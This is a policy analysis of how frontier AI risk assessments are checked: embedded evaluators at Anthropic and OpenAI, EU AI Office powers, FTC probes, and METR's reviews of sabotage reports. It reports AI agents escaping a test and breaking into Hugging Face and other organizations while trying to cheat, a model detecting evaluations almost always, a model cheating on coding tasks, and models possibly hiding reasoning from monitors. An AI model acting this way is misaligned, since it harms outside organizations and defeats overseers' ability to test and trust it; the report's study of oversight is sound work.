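Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. They may skip the external evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they have made a proper search and found nobody qualified. The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" important. A company can truthfully report that it found nobody if the standard is very strict, and can hire almost anyone if it is very loose.

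The AI Office has started to set that bar. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organizations a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the general idea that evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts liked the proposal overall but wanted clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office has warned that its views may change.

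In the EU, the AI Office judges the evidence that the evaluator supplies. The provider sends the results to the office, which can check for itself if it has doubts and can appoint its own experts. In Illinois, nobody in the state government is responsible for checking the auditor's work, so a careless audit may go unnoticed.

### Evaluators inside the company

The newest arrangement is embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, an invitation to a second workshop, defines it as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The idea is based on the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

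In September 2026, after a run of incidents, the leaders of several AI companies called for evaluators of this kind. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in its offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) on the French technology site Clubic. This is a real improvement, because Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the August misalignment claims altogether. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

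OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but objected that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September and had not delivered it. Transluce, one of the four, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, so the pilot isn't quite an embedded evaluation under the Commission's definition.

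| Evaluator and host | Access | What the host can do to the report | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Redact, but not veto | Its risk assessments, and whether redactions affected its findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Two reports, including how redactions limited the conclusions |
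| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Request redaction of non-public information | One report, covering released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Its own findings |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models, during training | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Some findings; its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

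Under the terms, Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish anything about that model. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn least about internal models, which it already knows least about. California and New York left the same gap when they kept the summaries on internal use confidential.

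Apollo's staff can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but Apollo can't publish what it learns that way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands an informal remark. It also means that if an employee privately warns Apollo about a bad test, Apollo can investigate but can't publish the warning on the employee's word alone.

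Goodfire, which works on interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), differs from the others because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find problems during training. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right, though the work may be useful. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

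### What happens to the evidence

Evaluators need to be able to publish evidence as well as see it, because readers have to take their word for whatever the company removes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence can be withheld. METR could freely state its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

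Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. A detailed account of how a leading lab speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals, and nobody worried about AI risk should want them to have it. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure what to make of it. Such evidence benefits most from a second opinion, which the redactions prevent. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the lawyer Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. It creates some, since METR can say that it disagrees, but nobody else can check whether METR is right.

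In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, says she thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Financial auditors have settled rules about what counts as income, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Companies also don't yet make standard safety claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute. Until they do, Cotra argues, the evidence itself has to be public, because the field can't build standards out of private judgments.

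Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) can be read as a partial answer. Apollo wants developers to state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. Its own pilot takes this approach, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions that OpenAI has turned into claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

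Those claims are more specific than "the risk is low". The third is close to a question of fact, because Apollo can search OpenAI's records. The first is much harder to check, because failing to find rewards that would teach a model to deceive is weak evidence that none exist. Cotra's objection therefore applies to some claims more than others, and it seems to be a stronger reason to have evaluators publish as much evidence as they can than to keep them out until the methods mature. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said when METR moved in that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, makes the same point in its title.

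### The company picks the judge

In nearly all of these arrangements the company that needs a good verdict chooses who will give it, and often pays for it.

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it acknowledged in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

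On the same day, more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organizations. The signatories want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods, their access and the terms they work under. They say no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business because it is a major customer of the company it evaluates. The signatories also want each company to embed several organizations and let them disclose where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

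*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that the Forum's own members are closely tied to the industry through donors and a revolving door of staff. Page Hedley, for example, runs the evaluator Guidelight and used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Past employment is weak evidence of bias on its own, since people also leave AI companies because they dislike what they saw there, and anyone able to judge these models has probably worked in or around the industry.

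The more specific criticisms are stronger. The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to report the terms of its pilot. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could accept a much better paid job at the company halfway through assessing it. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also can't address what is probably the company's most important source of influence, its power to decide which evaluators to use again.

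A developer's control over access can lead even an honest evaluator that takes no payment to soften its wording. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and a place to work. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and will agree with Transluce on the details of a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

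The best evidence on what happens when firms choose and pay their auditors comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required each polluting plant to choose and pay an outside auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported the results to the regulator.

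In a two-year experiment, 233 of 473 plants were randomly chosen to follow new audit rules, while the other 240 carried on as before. The regulator's side assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants at random. Auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant couldn't reward a favorable reading. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

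Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference also held for audit firms that worked under both systems, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the honesty of individual auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

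In AI, the lesson applies most obviously to Illinois, where the developer will hire the auditor much as a Gujarati plant did, and to Accenture. But there are several reasons to apply it cautiously.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy all at once, so it can't separate their effects or show that pooled funding alone would work. Repeat measurements may well have been the important part, and they are the hardest part to copy. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instrument, but no equivalent measurement can show which of two evaluators is wrong about whether a model has a hidden tendency to deceive.

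Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that received the reports and could act on them. The plants presumably cleaned up because a truthful report could lead the regulator to act against them. An honest audit gives an AI developer less reason to change in a state whose officials can't reject an assessment.

The Gujarati auditors were commercial firms, numerous, little known to the public and competing for cheap routine work. METR and Apollo are few and prominent, and they depend on their reputation for candor among donors and researchers as much as on any one company. In at least one encouraging case, METR publicly found significant issues with the rigor of Anthropic's February argument, and by October Anthropic had given it more access than anyone else. A skeptic can reply that this is one company, at a time when the whole industry was under pressure to look open,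 and that nobody sees the criticisms an evaluator decides not to make.

### Fixing the incentives, and licensing

Pooled funding is the easiest reform to agree on, since Anthropic already favors it. A levy on developers could pay for it, much as New York already charges them for the running costs of its AI office. Random assignment is harder because SecureBio knows biology and Goodfire knows how to look inside a neural network, so neither could do the other's work, and a lottery among two or three qualified groups wouldn't change much. A regulator could instead pick each developer's evaluator, or at least approve the developer's choice, which would remove most of the threat that developers won't invite a critic back. Rules against evaluators taking jobs with companies they recently assessed would address one of Bak-Coleman's complaints, and OpenAI's protocols mention cooling-off periods.

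Somebody would still have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported for the news site CalMatters that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while their lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would not need a license under the bill, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

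The case for licensing evaluators is that, without it, a law requiring an "independent evaluation" lets a developer hire a friendly consultancy and call the result independent. The sponsors of New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 want state-licensed examiners, and California is setting up a system to certify independent reviewers. The case against is that a license certifies a method as well as a person, and Cotra is right that the methods are not ready. A licensing office could easily approve firms that are good at paperwork and exclude small research groups that invent better tests, when there are already too few evaluators.

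A reasonable compromise would be to license evaluators on independence now and keep the competence requirements loose. A state can check who owns an evaluator, who pays it and where its staff worked last year without a theory of how to measure deception in AI models. The AI Office's draft scores both independence and competence, and it is possible to give the independence scores more weight.

The AI Office is still asking for advice about most of this. Its invitation to the January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation cites the Forum's letter, Apollo's principles and a white paper by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, as examples of proposals. The office asks, among other things, whether a regulator such as itself should grade evaluators, what evaluators should be allowed to see, how long they should stay, and who should settle disputes when they want to widen an assessment. It also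 asks on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should show that a redaction affected the conclusions. METR, Apollo and Transluce have already negotiated individual contracts that let them say when a redaction affected their conclusions.

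## Does a public agency have the staff and legal reach to judge?

Much of the case for private auditors depends on doubt that a public agency can hire enough experts, or get enough legal access, to judge a frontier model itself. The AI Office is the best test of this doubt, because no other public body in the EU or the United States has such strong powers over developers. But it has had those powers only since 2 August 2026, so its record covers about four months.

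### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described them that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules, because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Separately, some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, but Virkkunen did not say which ones or how many. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been talking closely with them for months.

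Some reports merged the two groups. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that more than 30 providers received questions about systemic risk. The Commission has not published a list. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

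In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the safety advice they receive. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their risk-assessment duties under Article 55.

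The AI Office questioned dozens of companies within about three weeks of getting its powers. But most of what officials have described concerns companies' general practices, and they have not mentioned asking anyone to defend the conclusion of a particular risk assessment. Halden's answers would have shown whether it let outsiders test its model and whether it took their advice, but probably not that it marked refusals as wrong answers.

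The Commission also seems to be using its powers cautiously. Article 91 appears to allow a fine after a first request, but according to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request if a company ignores the first, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores both. The second request would make a fine easier to defend in court, but it gives a reluctant company more time to delay.

### The summer's incidents and the follow-up

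The AI Office's next requests concerned incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organizations. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. According to Narayan, OpenAI had switched off the agents' usual safeguards for the test, and the agents found a way to communicate and got onto the internet together. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organizations during testing. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

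OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews article summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

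This is the best evidence so far that legal powers can get more information than voluntary disclosure. The companies had decided how much to hand over, and the AI Office could insist on more, whereas an evaluator working under a contract could only have complained or left.

The request for every case was also well chosen. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act required about a May incident, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A company that failed to report one incident may have failed to report others. Members of the scientific panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communication during testing in May and let the training continue. If that is right, a regulator would learn more from OpenAI's internal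 records from that spring than from the report the company published in August.

It's too early to know whether the AI Office can do much with the replies. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson answered that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). About five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had taken no formal step against either company beyond those requests. That may be slow, or it may be normal for a regulator that expects a court to check its work.

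### Does the AI Act cover models in testing?

The incidents all happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied then. The question also affects other models, because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, as Anthropic intended for Model 2. If the act doesn't apply, the AI Office has no right to see the risk assessment for such a model, however many staff it has.

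On the narrow reading, the act doesn't cover a model until its release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A Huxiu article argues that the duties to evaluate a model, report serious incidents and keep it secure therefore don't begin until release. Article 2 of the act also excludes research, testing and development before release. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service.

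The Commission reads the act more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The text partly supports this reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess the risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Under the act's preamble, providers should evaluate a model before first releasing it, which they can do only during development.

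An anonymous Commission official made a more modest claim to Euronews, saying that the Commission will not enforce the act in the testing phase, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The broad reading is stronger for a model that the developer later sells. Once Halden releases its model, the Commission can reasonably ask how the company assessed it during training, because Article 55 would make little sense otherwise. Halden could not object that the assessment took place before release.

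For a model that never goes on sale, the narrow reading seems stronger. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and under the act's definitions an unreleased research model isn't one. The argument about escape is sensible but has little support in the act's text. Hugging Face suffered a real attack, but nobody supplied it with an AI model. The act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but there the phrase refers to planned trials, not accidents.

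Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of an unreleased research model, according to Narayan, but Stan reported that the company's flagship model was also involved. If the flagship was already on sale in the EU, the Commission could build a case on that model alone. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the act about the attack. That makes it a little awkward for OpenAI to argue that the act didn't apply, although a careful company might notify a regulator without accepting that it had to.

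Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies kept their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident. This would be a sensible start, because the Commission could compare what a company did with what it promised. But the code is a way of complying with the act, so it probably can't extend the act to models the act doesn't already cover.

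Only a court can settle whether the act applies before a model is released, and a formal investigation would be the most likely way to get a ruling. The Commission may have reason to choose its first case carefully, because a ruling that the act doesn't apply before release would leave the AI Office unable to examine the models that worry its advisers most.

Other EU law may not fill the gap. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which left open who pays when a model causes harm during a test. Jahangir (2026) discussed this in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the general rules on defective products, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will.

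### American laws that name internal use

California and New York avoided most of this dispute by writing internal use into their laws. According to Huxiu, the Illinois act explicitly lists development among the activities it covers. These laws therefore apply whether or not an escaped agent counts as a product.

But the states can do little with that legal reach. If Halden kept its model in-house, Cal OES would receive a summary stating that the risk was low and could not demand the transcripts. The EU's AI Office could demand them if it had jurisdiction, but Halden's lawyers would contest that. Neither system currently gives officials a reliable way to check a company's assessment of a model it keeps in-house.

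The federal government is also contesting the states' legal reach. Spangler reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In the same Newsday article, a White House official said a patchwork of state laws would harm American innovation. Governor Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override the states.

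### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has asked for safety documents without any law on frontier AI. It relies on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. The agency also wanted documents on safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic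 said the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

On paper, the FTC can therefore get more information from a company than the state officials who enforce SB 53 can get without suing. It can ask for internal emails about a test and question the people who ran it. It doesn't have to show first that a model is on the market, but it needs a plausible link to a practice that could harm consumers.

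The FTC would instead judge Halden's public claims. Suppose Halden relied on its flawed quiz to tell customers that its model posed little risk. The FTC would ask whether that claim misled customers in a way that mattered to them. A claim can be deceptive even if the company sincerely believed it, so Halden would not have the good-faith defense that SB 53 gives it. But if Halden had made no public claim about toxins, the FTC would have much less basis for a case over the quiz. A developer could therefore reduce its exposure to the FTC by publishing less, although California wants developers to publish more.

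The inquiry shows that an agency can demand evidence about AI safety under an old law, but not yet that the FTC can evaluate that evidence. The public may never find out whether it can, because the agency can close an investigation without publishing what it read. If the FTC finds a violation, it usually can't fine a company for a first offense under its general power. It has often settled privacy cases with orders that require outside assessments for 20 years, and a company that breaks such an order can be fined heavily. A similar order could require OpenAI or Anthropic to accept an outside auditor.

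Private lawsuits may also reveal documents. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### The people to do the work

The AI Office has few staff for the work it may have to do. Stan reported in July that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two counts may cover slightly different groups, but both come to around 40 specialists.

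Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI. At that rate, teams inside six developers would take all 36 people in the evaluation unit, leaving nobody to read model reports or replies to information requests.

A small unit can still do good work if it is selective about its cases. METR's criticism of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 came mostly from close reading and did not require a large laboratory. A good reader with the right to demand transcripts could have caught Halden's mistake in an afternoon. A larger staff matters more for harder work, such as testing whether a model hides its abilities, and for keeping up when several companies release models in the same month.

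Martino Lena argues that access alone will not solve the problem, because providers still decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. More staff would not change that, although experienced staff would be more likely to notice when a company had stopped testing too early. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers and now needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. His claim about legal powers assumes the courts will accept the broad reading of the act.

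The AI Office can also get outside help. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model. The scientific panel can help too, but most of its members have academic jobs and serve part-time. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what its initial work should cover.

Some of the experts also have awkward ties to the industry. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which now has staff embedded at OpenAI. This needn't make his advice less honest, but the AI Office would have to decide whether to use it in a case against OpenAI. So few people know how to test these models that a regulator that excludes everyone with industry connections may have hardly anyone left to ask.

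New York started with even less. DIGIT's first full-time hire, in September 2026, was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. That background suits checking that companies register, file their quarterly summaries and report incidents on time, which is most of what DIGIT must do from January 2027. He was not hired from a job testing models, but DIGIT has no power to test any. The office could grow, since the developers pay its running costs. Its first year will show whether it wants to use its power to write rules. If it required full assessments, it would need staff who could understand them.

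Cal OES has a similar mismatch. It mainly handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes, and even a large team of AI specialists there would have only incident reports and summaries to read. More staff will help the AI Office more than they would help Cal OES, because the AI Office already has powers for them to use.

The best evidence that a government can hire people who test frontier models comes from the United Kingdom. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

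That result shows both skill at testing and a limit of testing. If a model nearly always suspects it is being tested, its good behavior during the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, whoever runs the test. The AI Office would face the same problem even with every power in the act.

The British record also doesn't show whether a regulator could do as well. The institute has relied on cooperation, and developers may be more willing to open their models to a body that can't fine them. A company under formal investigation would probably have its lawyers dispute each request for access. But the institute has to accept whatever access a developer offers, and the AI Office doesn't. It will be unclear which of these matters more until the AI Office orders its first evaluation and a developer decides whether to fight it.

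## Does outside review improve assessments?

Expert staff and legal access are worth having only if outside review improves risk assessments. A reviewer can get the author to correct a particular document, and authors who expect a review can learn to write better assessments from the start. The long US record of environmental review is mostly evidence about this learning, while METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly evidence about correction.

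An ideal test would send a random half of assessments to a reviewer and have someone else compare the two halves. No such comparison exists for impact statements or for frontier AI. The Gujarat experiment had a comparison group, but the plants in both groups had auditors, so it can't show what happens without outside review.

### What 35 years of EPA grades show

Tzoumis and Finegold (2000), in *Looking at the quality of draft environmental impact statements over time*, studied the EPA's ratings of 9,405 draft statements filed between 1970 and 1997, which covered both the project's impact and the adequacy of the draft. Ratings fell over time, although the researchers had expected them to rise as agencies gained experience. The top rating was hard to achieve on either scale. The three agencies that filed the most drafts (the Forest Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Federal Highway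 Administration) did not perform consistently.

Tzoumis (2007), in *Comparing the quality of draft environmental impact statements by agencies*, extended the study to 1998 to 2004 and added the Bureau of Land Management. Drafts still lacked information, and the EPA still raised concerns about the projects and sometimes objected to them. Tzoumis found it more disturbing that some agencies occasionally received bursts of the lowest ratings.

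These results don't fit well with one reason the EPA gave for dropping the grades in 2018, which was that agencies had become better at writing drafts. But the data stop 14 years before the memorandum, so Brittany Bolen, who ended the ratings, could still have been right.

Thirty-five years of outside grading had no visible effect on this measure, which suggests that grading doesn't teach authors to write better assessments. But ratings depend on reviewers' judgment, and the EPA's reviewers may have become stricter as environmental science advanced. The manual they used from 1984, halfway through the period, may also have changed their standards. The mix of projects may have changed too. If agencies got better at keeping milder projects out of the process, the remaining drafts would have covered harder cases.

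A more basic problem with using these ratings as a test is that the EPA graded drafts, which the lead agency wrote before hearing the EPA's criticism, and did not publish ratings of final statements. The ratings would be the same even if the EPA had persuaded every agency to fix every fault before the final statement. Keystone XL got a second graded draft only because the first was bad enough to need redoing.

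Rising grades would also have been ambiguous, because an agency that files dozens of statements can learn which headings reviewers look for and fill them in without doing better science. In a fairer test, specialists would have compared drafts with final statements without knowing which was which.

The main recommendation in both studies was that someone should track the ratings and publish them together. The EPA stopped issuing the ratings eleven years after the second study.

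The EPA could refer a case to the Council on Environmental Quality, which could respond with a definite recommendation. But the EPA made few referrals, and they were a last resort. Their success rate might only reflect whether the EPA referred hopeless cases or picked ones it expected to win, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the thousands of ordinary comment letters.

The Netherlands separates these questions more cleanly. The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, an independent body of experts, judges whether an environmental report has the information needed for a decision, and the public authorities then decide about the project. The commission's role is close to METR's in AI. The commission's verdicts are still opinions, however, and a trend in them would be as hard to interpret as the trend in the EPA's grades.

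### METR's reviews, before and after revision

METR's reviews come closer to testing whether outside review leads to corrections, because METR recorded its objections to three of Anthropic's documents both before and after the company revised them. METR calls an issue "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the conclusion, "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim, and "critical" if it is likely to affect the conclusion. It raised no critical issues in these reviews.

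| Anthropic document | METR's issues before revision | METR's issues after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Section on automated research, February 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

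The first two documents are about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The best example of a useful correction is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, which makes clean reasoning much less reassuring.

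Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the published report could not have asked that question, and Anthropic had apparently not considered it carefully enough before METR raised it.

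To check Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed, METR also asked to interview staff who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic agreed. By the time METR published, it had managed to interview only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. The method is sensible, but one interview is a very small sample.

The second review was quicker and led to fewer substantive changes. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and sent a revised report on Opus 4.6 within three weeks. The revision resolved two of the eight significant issues METR had raised. One was that Anthropic's argument assumed misalignment would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, though it might also come from earlier stages. The other was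 that the report did not say clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

Both could be fixed by writing a better argument, but most of the remaining issues would have needed new experiments. Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without examining in depth how often the model recognized them as tests, or how its behavior changed when it did. Nor had it used training to bring out, and directly measure, the model's full ability to reason without writing its thoughts down. A few weeks of review seem to have improved the argument more than the evidence behind it.

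The one exception was an issue that METR still listed after the revision. METR thought Anthropic's case depended partly on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. It wanted the report to state this condition, which the previous year's sabotage report had included and Anthropic could have restored in a sentence.

METR also contributed its own evidence, finding that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. This was probably more than twice as often as the previous version, though METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous. It argued that if Anthropic's alignment tests had missed behavior like this, they might have missed something worse. Anthropic, in turn, told METR privately that its test of whether the model could complete a hidden task unnoticed had methodological problems,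 and that the model was probably worse at this than described in the report.

In the third document, the section on automated research, Anthropic resolved one significant issue, the miscounted survey answer. The reviewer's wider objections to the survey remained, and it had already raised some of them in the March sabotage review.

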